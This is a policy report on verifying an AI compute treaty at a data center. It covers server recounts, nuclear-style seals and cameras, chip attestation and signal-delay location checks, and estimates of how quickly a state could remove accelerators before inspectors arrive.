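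In a data center hall, power and cooling are already in place and inspectors can start many servers at once, so the total would be well below the 148 hours in the table. Four teams could open 296 servers in about 25 hours, which fits within the Chemical Weapons Convention's 84 hours. If each server stopped for an hour, the site would lose only about 2,400 accelerator-hours, or 0.1% of its daily capacity (calculation). Stopping a large training run to open a few machines could lose more computing time, because the whole run may have to pause. Inspectors should therefore let the operator choose a convenient time within a short period, but never which machines to open.

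Inspectors can use the slowest check on only part of the sample. They could read all 12,500 labels, open 296 servers, and switch on 60 of those. If at least 5% of the site's servers were fakes that look real when opened, switching on 60 would find at least one 95% of the time (calculation). If there were fewer such fakes, inspectors would need to switch on more servers. To pass the opening check, a state has to make a replica with convincing boards for each server it removes, which costs far more than an empty casing.

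### How far a warehouse audit resembles a treaty inspection

The Super Micro auditors had little reason to look hard. They worked for the seller, two of whose managers allegedly wanted the sales to continue, and one of those managers allegedly helped choose the auditor. Treaty inspectors would work for an international body or a rival government and would have strong reason to find a violation. They could also choose which machines to open, if negotiators had secured that right. Managed access could take the right away, because a state allowed to cover racks or choose which rooms to offer would have the same power over the sample that Chang allegedly had over the audit.

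The Commerce Department's check is a closer comparison because government officials carried it out in another country. Its result is hard to judge. Prosecutors call the replicas an "attempt to pass" the inspection, but they do not say in their releases whether the officials opened a server or noticed anything wrong. Within three months the government had charges and camera footage, but investigators may have started earlier.

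Replicas were easier to use in this setting than they would be at a running data center. Boxed servers in a warehouse are cold, silent and disconnected, like replicas, while an inspector in a working hall would expect warm air, network traffic and a steady power draw from every rack. Storerooms and warehouses therefore deserve more suspicion. An honest owner has little reason to leave thousands of new accelerators in boxes, since they lose value every month. A treaty could require states to declare any hardware in storage and to keep it below a fixed share of each site's hardware. At the example site, a limit of 5% would allow 625 boxed servers, and one team of inspectors could open 60 of them in 20 hours (calculation).

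Company-1 also seems to have had plenty of warning. The replicas were ready in August, and some were still available in December. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may have 120 hours before inspectors get inside. That would be enough time to arrange thousands of existing replicas, but hardly enough to manufacture them. A state that planned to remove hardware would therefore have to order replicas early, which would leave orders and invoices, and the workshop's employees might talk.

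A state could prepare far better than the three men and their pass-through company did. It could build replicas in a server factory, using genuine casings and boards and real but broken accelerators, and keep the cameras off during the work. Reading labels would not expose these replicas, and opening the servers might not either. Inspectors would have to rely on switching machines on and on records from before the removal. If the site used foreign accelerators, the state still could not alter the manufacturer's record of which modules went into which chassis.

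## Can seals and cameras keep hardware in place?

A recount shows what a site holds on the day inspectors visit. In the months between visits, nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has opened a container or moved an item. They call this continuity of knowledge. It lets them repeat their measurements less often, according to the IAEA handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011).

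Seals and cameras don't stop anyone from taking a server. An intact seal is only evidence that what inspectors counted is still there. If half the servers in a storeroom are dummies when inspectors seal it, an intact seal a year later shows only that the same mix of real servers and dummies is still there.

### Metal, fibre-optic and electronic seals

The IAEA's *Small Device Big Effect* describes the metal seal the agency has used since the 1960s, a copper and brass capsule no larger than a coin. An inspector passes a wire around or through whatever must stay shut, threads it between the two halves of the capsule and snaps them together. The inner surfaces carry random scratches and smears of solder, which the IAEA records before the seal is used. At a later visit the inspector examines the container and the wire, cuts the wire and takes the seal to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare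 the markings with the earlier images. A substitute seal would have different markings, whereas a serial number sticker can be moved between servers, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case.

The drawback of the metal seal is that the result of checking it arrives after the inspector has left the site. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes the search for a replacement that inspectors can check in the field. The new seal needs no tools to attach, according to the IAEA's *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology*, and is gradually replacing the metal seal.

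Inspectors can already check fibre-optic seals on the spot. The COBRA seal replaces the wire with a cable of many plastic strands, and closing the seal cuts some of them at random. Light shone through the cable then makes a unique pattern of dots, which the inspector photographs and compares with a photo taken at installation. The IAEA uses about 2,000 of these seals a year, usually together with metal seals.

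An electronic seal also records when it was opened. The model in the 2011 handbook sends a pulse of light around a fibre loop about eight times a second and stores the date, time and duration of every opening. If someone opens the seal's housing, it erases the cryptographic keys that prove its messages are genuine. Inspectors can read it remotely. A successor had reached eight facilities in four countries by mid-2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

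In 2021 the IAEA verified 27,900 seals, more than 17,000 of them passive, meaning they need no power. According to undated figures from the American Nuclear Society, it also has 1,563 surveillance cameras. A single data center could strain a worldwide inspectorate working at this scale.

### How many seals would the example site need?

Whether seals and cameras can keep hardware in place depends on what inspectors seal, and even more on how often the operator has a lawful reason to open it. All the figures in the table are calculations that assume 30 outside doors including the loading docks, ten truck visits a day, five storage cages that technicians open once a week, and four eight-accelerator servers to a rack. Repairs range from 14 a day, if technicians open a rack only to replace an accelerator, to 39, if every hardware fault requires a visit.

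| What inspectors seal | Seals in place | Lawful openings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Outside doors and loading docks | 30 | about 3,650, nearly all at the docks |
| Storage cages | 5 | 260 |
| Racks of 72 accelerators | 1,390 | 5,000 to 14,000 |
| Racks of four servers | 3,125 | 5,000 to 14,000 |
| Individual servers | 12,500 | 5,000 to 14,000 |
| Weekly crate of faulty accelerators | 1 | 52 |

Nuclear seals mostly go on things that nobody needs to open for months or years. In a data center, the storage cages are the closest equivalent. If the site keeps 5,000 spare accelerators boxed, five seals protect 5% of its hardware, and technicians can take out a week's supply of about 98 at a time. Doors that no truck uses also suit sealing, although a seal on a fire exit has to let the door open in an emergency. Sealing the loading docks makes sense only at night or during an inspection.

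Single-use seals are a poor fit for running racks, because sealing every rack would mean replacing 5,000 to 14,000 seals a year at one site. The IAEA verified 17,000 passive seals worldwide in 2021. If an inspector spent a quarter of an hour at each repair, this would take between three and a half and ten hours a day (calculation). Electronic seals would reduce this burden, because the IAEA lets the operator's staff attach them if inspectors verify them before removal. Up to 32 seals close together can share one connection, so 3,125 racks would need about 98 connections and 1,390 racks about 44 (calculation).

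Inspectors could then compare the log of openings with the repair tickets and ask about any opening that has no ticket. But the log does not show what the technician removed. A technician with a genuine ticket for one faulty accelerator has access to the other 71 in the rack, or the other 31 in a rack of four servers, so someone has to watch the repair or check the rack afterwards.

Someone could also get through the enclosure without breaking the seal. The IAEA examines the whole sealing system, meaning the enclosure, the wire and the seal, and it uses lasers to map the surface of some storage casks for signs of cutting and rewelding. A server rack is harder to seal than a steel cask with one lid because it is built for easy access, with doors and removable panels on several sides, and some racks have no doors. For a seal to be useful, inspectors would first have to fit a cage or locking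 frame that does not block airflow.

Where rack seals work, they make a recount much quicker. Suppose someone has removed 1,000 accelerators from 31 racks of four servers each. By the sampling rule for serial numbers, checking 286 of the 3,125 rack seals at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one opened seal. One inspector spending two minutes on each seal could finish in under ten hours, while a team of two would need 99 hours to open a comparable sample of servers (calculation).

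Seals would work far better on hardware that a treaty requires to stay switched off. Nobody has to repair an idle server, so inspectors could verify a hall once and seal its doors. For large stores, the IAEA has begun to use laser curtains, which detect anything entering a defined area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask separately. It had installed them at five facilities in four countries by the end of 2024. A data center could use one across a storeroom, but technicians would trigger it constantly in a working hall.

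### Seals on departing trucks and during a short inspection

Inspectors who have watched workers load a truck can seal its doors at the dock. The team at the gate then only has to check the seal, which takes a minute or two. A full replacement of the example site's hardware would take 116 to 210 sealed trucks (calculation). For the weekly crate of faulty accelerators, someone must also check the seal at the repair centre. The centre may be in another country, so the treaty would need an inspector or a trusted customs officer there.

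In a challenge inspection, seals could prevent the inspected state from showing the same servers twice. Four people need about nine hours to read every label at the example site. If they seal each hall as they finish it, nobody can wheel counted servers into the next hall unnoticed. For short jobs like this, the IAEA has an adhesive seal that it trusts for no more than 24 hours. Electronic seals would suit a longer count.

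Passive seals reveal a removal only when someone inspects them. Between quarterly visits, even 1,000 H100s could exceed the draft treaty's training limit. Reading seals remotely is therefore more than a convenience at a data center, because it could reveal a removal between visits.

### Cameras at the docks and in the aisles

The IAEA requires a camera to view the whole area of interest and to take pictures often enough to catch a moving item at least twice, so that a reviewer can tell which way it went. A worker takes about ten seconds to push a pallet across ten metres of loading dock, so one picture every five seconds would barely satisfy this rule. The IAEA's newer cameras can take one picture per second, which would satisfy it easily (calculation).

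Putting one camera on each of the 30 doors would be a modest installation, but covering the aisles would take many more. With 20 racks to a row and a camera at each end of every aisle, the example site would need about 310 cameras for racks of four servers, or 140 for racks of 72 (calculation). The larger figure is a fifth of the number of cameras that the IAEA uses at nuclear facilities around the world, according to the American Nuclear Society.

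Dock cameras are more cost-effective than aisle cameras because every rack, and nearly every server, has to leave through a door. They are less useful for detecting a single accelerator carried out in a bag. Aisle cameras show which rack a technician opened and roughly what came out. Inspectors could start with cameras at docks, storerooms and staff exits, and add aisle cameras only if the treaty's threshold is low enough for small parts to matter.

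Cameras can also record operations that are too long for inspectors to attend throughout. The IAEA films the refuelling of reactors, which can take weeks, and inspectors later compare the images with what the operator declared. Inspectors could monitor a three-month replacement of accelerators in much the same way.

The people who control the building can tamper with a camera, so the device has to show when they have done so. The IAEA's newer cameras keep their sensitive parts inside an electronically sealed core and cryptographically sign the data, so a reviewer can detect substituted images. One of the older multi-camera systems runs for about 48 hours without outside power. Footage of a dark hall is inconclusive, so the IAEA developed battery-powered lights. The handbook also lists a range finder, then under development, to counter tampering in front of the lens.

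Seals and cameras will still fail sometimes. The IAEA reported availability above 99.9% for its digital surveillance, electronic seals and other field systems in the year to June 2025, but it keeps spare parts and maintains those systems regularly. A treaty should say what happens when a camera fails. If the gap in coverage affects one aisle with 40 racks of four servers, an inspector can read all 160 labels in about half an hour (calculation) and open a few machines. If every failure led to a recount, the inspected state would gain little from causing a failure deliberately.

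### Reviewing the footage

If 310 cameras each took a picture every five seconds, they would produce more than five million images a day (calculation), nearly all showing an empty aisle. The IAEA's review software skips to the images in which something changed. The agency has since added deep learning, which it had authorised for reviewing images at seven Canadian facilities by mid-2025. It reports a "substantial reduction" in the time inspectors spend on review, but the document containing that claim gives no figure for the reduction and no error rate. A program trained on fuel casks would need retraining to recognise servers.

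Linking seals to cameras shortens the review further. An electronic seal can trigger a camera when opened, so reviewers can go straight to the footage of the open cage or rack. They would then check that a repair ticket exists, that one accelerator came out, and that it reached the storeroom for faulty parts.

Inspectors might not need software to review footage from the loading docks. If each truck takes an hour to load and a reviewer watches at eight times normal speed, ten trucks a day would take 75 minutes to review (calculation). The footage would show how many crates left, but if the crates are opaque, inspectors would need the manifest, a search or a scan to find out what was in them.

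### What the operator would not want filmed

A camera in an aisle would record the cabling between racks, the faces of staff, customers' names on cabinets and any custom hardware. A competitor might work out from the cabling and layout how a company connects its accelerators. Operators therefore have reason to resist aisle cameras, and inspectors cannot just ask them for trust, because the body that runs the cameras may include nationals of a rival power. Cameras at loading docks would reveal much less, and delivery drivers already see those areas every day.

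Nuclear inspectors have faced the same objection, and some of their solutions would also work for data centers. Images can stay on site until inspectors come to review them. Newer cameras let the inspectorate and the state share a device without weakening the evidence, so the state knows exactly what the inspectors can see. The IAEA generally does not give individual governments detailed information from its equipment, and it decides on exceptions case by case.

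Keeping images on site brings back the problem of delay. A reasonable compromise would be to transmit only the camera's condition. The IAEA already collects this data nightly from its remote systems, and technicians use it to find faults. The treaty body would learn within a day that a camera had stopped, without receiving any images. Electronic seals could send their opening times too, although this would reveal how often the operator's hardware fails.

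Automatic alarms would disclose even less. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes radio and acoustic sensors in a data center that would send the verifier only an alarm if there were a violation. Dock cameras could work the same way, but someone would have to examine the software that decides what counts as a server. Both sides would then face the same difficulties as with a sealed computer that reads X-ray images.

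### How much weight can they carry?

Independent studies have found ways to defeat many kinds of seal. Researchers writing for the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, also criticized a "disturbing tendency" to reuse equipment from domestic nuclear security in treaties. They cite the metal seal as an example and say it was changed very little for international use, although staff at American laboratories claim otherwise. The setting matters because under a treaty the site's owner may be the suspect, with months to defeat a seal and a state's laboratories to help. The same concern applies to the site's own fences and cameras.

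Inspectors say they do not rely on seals alone. Each seal has unique markings, an outside body assesses every approved design for weaknesses, and cameras often watch the same place. For especially important stores, inspectors use two independent systems so that they still know what is inside if one fails. The IAEA approved such an arrangement for a dry storage facility in Brazil in the year to June 2025. Inspectors also check the contents at random. Combining these measures works well when they are independent, but a state may be able to weaken several at once if the same guards let people into the hall, maintain the lights and accompany the inspectors.

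Proposals for AI treaties differ in how much they rely on the combination of seals and cameras. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could install cameras at once. They expect access to the buildings to be harder to get politically, though easier if a few countries hold most of the chips. They also discuss an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. The enclosure would protect a secure device, and they think one version of that device could be ready within two years and fitted to existing chips. Such an enclosure would deter removal far more strongly than a seal, but a clumsy technician could set it off by accident and ruin an expensive accelerator.

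Baker and colleagues are more cautious about hardware. They list tamper-proof server enclosures as an open research problem, since these still have to be designed and manufactured. They also expect that a state could probably get around monitoring devices inside and beside the chips until research has advanced substantially. They want pilot projects, and teams that try to break the designs, before anyone depends on them. Inspectors could still seal a storage cage today, but these concerns count against sealing 12,500 servers and leaving them for a year.

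Cankaya goes further and treats physical security as a precondition for everything else. The paper mainly describes a system for checking what chips compute, using devices that record network traffic, and those devices are only as reliable as their physical protection. Someone must therefore continuously monitor the outside perimeter, who enters and leaves the data center, and which devices they touch. Any seals are checked only occasionally, on a random sample. Cankaya considers seals a helpful layer but thinks full assurance against a highly capable state is unlikely in the near future, "if ever".

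Cankaya also argues that imperfect layers can be enough. A state may secretly rehearse an attack on copies of the equipment, but in the real building it has to get past every layer each time, and a single failure exposes it. This argument is persuasive for a slow removal of many small loads, but weaker for one large removal just before the state leaves the treaty, when exposure no longer matters much to it.

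Cost is unlikely to decide whether seals and cameras are used. Cankaya hopes to keep verification below 1% of the price of the monitored hardware. At the 2025 price of H100s, the example site's accelerators would cost about $3.1 billion, 1% of which is $31 million. Even at an assumed $20,000 per installed camera, 310 aisle cameras would cost about $6 million, or 0.2% of the accelerators' price (calculation). Over the years, staff to answer the alarms would cost more than the cameras.

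Most of those alarms will have innocent causes. If 1% of the seals on 3,125 racks broke by accident each year, inspectors would find about 31 broken seals at an honest site, and opening the four servers in each of those racks at 20 minutes a server would take a team about 41 hours (calculation). Cankaya warns that the agreement may collapse under false accusations if inspectors treat every such anomaly as cheating, but that a state can hide a removal among them if both sides get used to calling them malfunctions. The treaty should therefore specify in advance that inspectors check the rack within a day or so, then review the footage, and do a wider count if an accelerator is missing.

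## Can chips prove their own identity and location?

Seals and cameras monitor the space around an accelerator. Recent accelerators can also respond to queries over a network, so inspectors could check every running chip at a site instead of only a sample. Most published work on this concerns US export controls, where the opponent is usually a smuggler. Under a treaty, the opponent could be a state with its own chip laboratories, in which case inspectors could trust the responses much less.

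### How a chip identifies itself

Engineers call the method device attestation. Each chip holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but producing one takes the private key. A check has four steps:

1. In the factory, the maker gives the chip its private key and issues a certificate that ties the matching public key to that chip.
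2. The verifier sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip signs the challenge, together with measurements of its own firmware, and sends back the result.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate and compares the measurements with the maker's records.

Because the number is new each time, a state can't record a genuine reply and send it again after the chip has left.

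NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data center GPUs, includes a check of this kind. According to NVIDIA, a program on each server collects signed measurements from the GPUs and sends them to NVIDIA's attestation service. The service compares them with reference values from NVIDIA's firmware builds and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand.

Attestation would expose dummy servers with transferred labels, because an empty casing has no key to sign with. It would also reduce the need for sampling, which is a poor way to find a single missing server. If inspectors challenged all 100,000 accelerators at the example site, the eight in the missing server would not reply, and the inspectors would know which rack to visit.

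A valid reply shows only that the challenge reached the chip with that key, which might be in another building. Inspectors can rule this out by cutting a hall's outside connections while they run the check, one hall at a time to limit the disruption to customers. They would also have to unpack and power up any servers in storage to check them.

Inspectors must also trust the chip's manufacturer. A state that controls a chip company could have it issue valid certificates for chips that don't exist, or plant a hidden weakness during production. Scher and Thiergart suggest the parties might need to evaluate each other's chip designs and test finished chips.

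Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which include the DGX B200 server and the GB200 rack but not the older H100 or H200. NVIDIA has stopped licensed sales of the H200 to China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but Fleet Intelligence could not attest any H200s already there. The H100 contains a private key, according to Scher and Thiergart, so another service might be able to attest it.

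### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can sign a challenge from anywhere with a network connection, so its signature doesn't show where it is. GPS is little help because its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The usual proposal is for a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, to send the challenge and measure how long the signed reply takes to come back.

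Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance *d* from the server in kilometres cannot exceed:

*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t*

A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore puts the chip within about 100 km. The true distance is normally shorter, because cables do not run straight and the equipment at both ends takes time to respond. A state can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier who could not rule out a radio link would have to allow for 150 km.

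Suppose the landmark server is 40 km from the example site and the fastest of many replies takes 1 millisecond. The table shows which locations fit that result, with all figures calculated for fibre.

| Chip's location | Distance from the server | Shortest possible round trip | Fits a 1 ms reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared site | 40 km | 0.4 ms | Yes |
| Warehouse across town | 55 km | 0.55 ms | Yes |
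| Another city | 300 km | 3 ms | No |
| Another country | 2,000 km | 20 ms | No |

The check would detect a move abroad, which is export officials' main concern, but not a move across town. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle of that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres (calculation), enough to contain a large city and its warehouses. A state that had prepared a second site in the same city could move hardware there and still pass.

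Verifiers could put a landmark server closer, even inside the hall, but uncertainty in how long the chip takes to sign would then limit the accuracy. An uncertainty of 0.1 milliseconds makes the distance uncertain by 10 km (calculation). Verifiers could also look for changes in reply times. If replies from one rack suddenly took 0.15 milliseconds longer, the rack might have moved 15 km. The network operator might also have rerouted a cable, so the change would justify a visit but not an accusation.

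### When a chip doesn't reply

A chip without power sends no signal, and a verifier cannot tell from the missing signal whether the chip is on a truck, at a repair centre or still in its rack during a power cut. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that delay checks offer little visibility during shipping and warehousing, which is when a removal is under way.

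Chips also often fail to reply for ordinary reasons. Each of the 80 to 96 failures expected every day at the example site might stop a server from replying for a few hours. If the site keeps 5,000 spare accelerators in boxes, those never reply. Inspectors could seal the spares in cages and ignore them, then check the other chips that don't reply against repair tickets. If a thousand accelerators stopped replying together and didn't resume, that would be about ten times a typical week's returns (calculation).

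The treaty would need a deadline for operators to account for accelerators that stop responding. If 1,000 B200 accelerators resumed work elsewhere, they would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about ten days (calculation). If the operator had to explain or show any silent accelerator within two days, inspectors would have about a week left to respond. Avellar proposes using delay checks first and following up anomalies with a video call or a visit. But she warns that a site could stage a video inspection, possibly using AI-generated footage, so a visit is safer when many chips are silent.

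In a challenge inspection at a declared site, the record of earlier replies would partly make up for the delay before inspectors arrive. If 1,000 accelerators replied the day before the notice and none replied the day after, inspectors would know how many to look for and in which halls. An undeclared site would have no such record, but its chips might still match ones that had stopped replying at a declared site, if someone had enrolled them there.

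### How well do chips protect their keys?

All of this fails if someone can copy the private key out of the chip. Another device could then sign in the chip's name from the declared site while the chip was used elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart judge that existing chips are "likely insecure" against the most capable states because they do not seem to have been tested extremely rigorously, though they admit that it is hard to be confident. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, also warn that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract the keys.

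In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected chips with better protection to take at least two years to develop. The separate secure device they proposed adding to existing chips could be ready sooner, but producing and fitting it would take another year and require temporary access to every chip. In its 2026 *Summary* of their work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute still calls for better tamper-proofing before anyone relies on this method.

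IAPS is more optimistic about the near term. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* called delay-based schemes the most promising approach, and Avellar thinks exporters could put them in place in about a year at fairly low cost, because chips already support the attestation they rely on. The two assessments differ mainly in the opponent they assume. Avellar wants to make smuggling more expensive and accepts that some smugglers will get through, while Scher and Thiergart assume a state willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. Avellar suggests export controls could test methods that a later AI agreement might use, but success against smugglers would be weak evidence of how those methods would fare against a state.

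Copying the chips' keys might be expensive even for a state. If every chip has its own key, removing 1,000 accelerators unnoticed means copying 1,000 keys. The attack would also have to leave the chips working, because the state wants to use them elsewhere. The worst case for inspectors is a cheap attack that works on every chip of one model, since the number of chips would then offer little protection.

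Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by its hardware fingerprint, the small physical differences between individual chips, so there would be no key to steal. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Under a treaty, it would have to tell apart 100,000 chips of the same model, even after years of wear.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, falls between these positions. It recommends delay checks backed by physical inspections to investigate leads, but finds "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only these two methods met the team's four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software fell short on security. The team also simulated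 more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks.

That cost comparison probably doesn't apply well to a treaty, because export officials have to visit chips scattered among many buyers around the world, whereas a single visit to the example site covers 100,000. CSET's recommendation that a certified third party operate the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, is more useful. Under a treaty, neither the inspected state nor its chip companies should control the servers alone.

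### NVIDIA's software and American law

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that, as part of an expansion of its export compliance programmes, it will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service, so that US officials can audit the identity and location of the hardware. NVIDIA says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as one example site holds. According to Voltgrid News, no outside party has checked that figure, and NVIDIA has not given a start date or a list of chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA will also visit customers after delivery, but has disclosed no penalties for those who refuse.

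It isn't clear how the service establishes location. According to NVIDIA's technical description, which doesn't mention timing signals, the service groups machines by where they were enrolled. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses server data and communication delays. TechSpot notes that customers manage the program on their own servers, so an operator could switch it off. The operator could not forge the signed part of the report without the key, but the GPU's signature does not by itself prove the location.

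Congress may soon require some form of checking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In early December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. According to Eastland, this was the last approval that congressional leaders needed. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, but the Act was not yet law.

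In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated delay checks on H100s.

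The Act might not lead to delay checks. The committee's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), also accepts periodic on-site audits or inventories, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that a site could move hardware out before an audit it expected. The text does not rule out surprise audits, so the force of this objection depends largely on the rules the department writes.

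Under a Commerce Department rule of 16 November, exporters need a licence to supply a data center that will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit also applies across linked data centers. Location checks can't enforce it, because a customer in another country can still use a chip that stays in its declared rack.

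### Trackers in shipments

American investigators also have a way to follow chips that are switched off. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* reports that they have secretly placed trackers in selected shipments at high risk of diversion to China. The report relies on two unnamed people, who said the practice covers only shipments under investigation.

Treaty inspectors could use trackers openly, for instance by putting one in the sealed weekly crate of faulty accelerators to show whether it went straight to the repair centre. Secret trackers would suit a treaty poorly, since a state that found one in its hardware could call it espionage and use it as a reason to refuse inspections. A tracker also shows only its own position. Repacking, as alleged in the Super Micro case, would leave behind any tracker in the original packaging, so someone at the destination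 would still have to open the crate and check the accelerators against the list.

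## How much could leave unnoticed when all the measures are combined?

A state that wanted to move hardware would choose the route and time at which the inspectors' measures are weakest. How much it could take depends on how fast workers can disconnect, pack and load the machines. In this scenario, the state removes 10,000 accelerators, 10% of those at the example site. They would fill 21 trucks if taken as 1,250 servers, or 12 trucks if taken as 139 racks (calculation).

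The state would also know what the inspectors were looking for, so it could move the suspicious hardware first. According to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the inspected state receives the inspection request, which has to include the information behind the suspicion (paragraphs 4 and 11).

### How fast racks and servers can leave

No one appears to have published a timed removal of modern AI racks, but records of other moves give a range. Titan, a US government supercomputer retired in 2019, had 200 cabinets. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020) reports that eight workers took 23 days to move them and related equipment, about 195 tonnes in all, onto 15 trucks. Before that, a contractor spent three days draining the refrigerant. SK tes, a disposal company, says in *Inside Data Center Decommissioning at Scale* (2026) that it removed over 400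 full racks from two sites, taking less than three weeks at each.

Hurried moves go much faster. In December 2022, Elon Musk decided to clear Twitter's servers out of a Sacramento data center, and his team moved over 700 racks in three days, according to Business Insider. Installation can also be fast. At xAI's Colossus, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to NVIDIA. The cluster had about 100,000 accelerators, though some may have arrived after training began.

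| Case | Racks a day (calculation) | Time to move 139 racks (calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, orderly removal | 9 | 16 days |
| SK tes, orderly removal | about 10 | about 2 weeks |
| Colossus, installation | about 70, at 72 accelerators each | 2 days |
| Twitter, hurried removal | about 230 | 14 hours |

Twitter's racks held ordinary servers and weighed about 1.1 tonnes each, according to the biography quoted in Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day Elon Musk Decided To Personally*. Liquid-cooled racks would probably take longer to remove, because workers have to shut off and disconnect the coolant as well as the power. By 3 p.m. on the first day in Sacramento, the team had loaded only four racks, and the company that ran the building ordered it to stop. A state with crews and trucks waiting could avoid much of this initial delay.

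The number of workers and lifts limits how quickly individual servers can be removed. In Principled Technologies' *Accelerate AI time to value with Dell Services* (2026), a test that Dell commissioned, engineers needed 25 minutes to mount two eight-accelerator servers in a rack and 35 minutes to cable them. If removal takes a pair of workers as long as installation, one pair would need 625 hours to remove 1,250 servers. Finishing in 48 hours would require 13 pairs working around the clock, or 52 people in 12-hour shifts (calculation). Each pair would also need a lift. Lenovo's *Install the chassis to rail* requires two people and a lift rated for 181 kg to mount one of its server chassis.

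Titan's rate gives a similar figure for racks. At 184 person-days for 200 cabinets, removing 139 racks in two days would take about 64 people (calculation). Mission Critical's *Taking a Value-Based Approach to Decommissioning* puts the Titan workforce at more than 40, but that count includes recycling and staff from several companies. If all 40 had worked the full 23 days, removing the 139 racks in two days would take about 320 people (calculation).

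Loading docks would limit only a removal much larger than 21 trucks. With two loading bays and an hour per truck, loading 21 trucks would take about 11 hours, while emptying the whole site would take 58 to 105 hours (calculation). Trucks can also run short. Musk's team used every available truck in Sacramento, according to Business Insider. A state, however, could use military vehicles.

Future racks may be harder to move. Meta expects to need racks of up to 256 accelerators by late 2027, too heavy to have their own wheels, and has designed a tug to move them, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* (2025). With racks that size, the scenario would involve only about 40 racks (calculation), but none could leave without a tug. Inspectors could seal a site's few tugs far more easily than its racks.

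At the other end, Dell claims that its racks can run workloads just over six hours after delivery. The claim is based on the Principled Technologies test, which covered only two accelerator servers and some smaller machines, so it is a poor guide to setting up 139 liquid-cooled racks. If the receiving site were ready and workers installed racks at the Colossus rate, the hardware could be running about two days after it arrived. Ten thousand accelerators as fast as the B200 would then exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a day (calculation). Allowing two days for removal and one for transport, a state could break the limit about six days after receiving notice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, inspectors might have been inside an undeclared site for only one day by then.

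### Three windows

At 70 racks a day, the state could barely finish the removal in the 48 hours before inspectors reach an undeclared site. The table uses the formula for truck searches to show what each part of the timetable contributes.

| Hours after notice | Racks that leave | Measures that work | Chance of detection (calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 24, no exit records | 70, on 6 trucks | Traffic counts outside the site | 53% with a road camera, close to zero without one |
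| 24 to 48, inspected state keeps the records | 69, on 6 trucks | Traffic counts, and comparing them with the state's log | 53% with a road camera; 74% if the state omits all six trucks from its log and each has a one in five chance of appearing in an outside record |
| After 48, inspectors at the gate | None in this scenario | Searches, scans, weighing | For six trucks, 98% or more if inspectors search them all; 47% to 70% if they search one in five |

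The 53% figure assumes that a camera on the public road counts heavy trucks, that an average of ten leave at random times on a normal day, and that inspectors later question any day with 16 or more. Six extra trucks a day would trigger this alarm on about half of days, so two days of removal would trigger it at least once 78% of the time. Moving the same hardware as individual servers would take ten or eleven extra trucks a day and raise that chance to 98% (calculation). An alarm would mean only that traffic was heavy, so inspectors would still have to find out what the trucks carried. Most of the trucks would have reached their destination by then, so the drivers and carriers may be the best sources.

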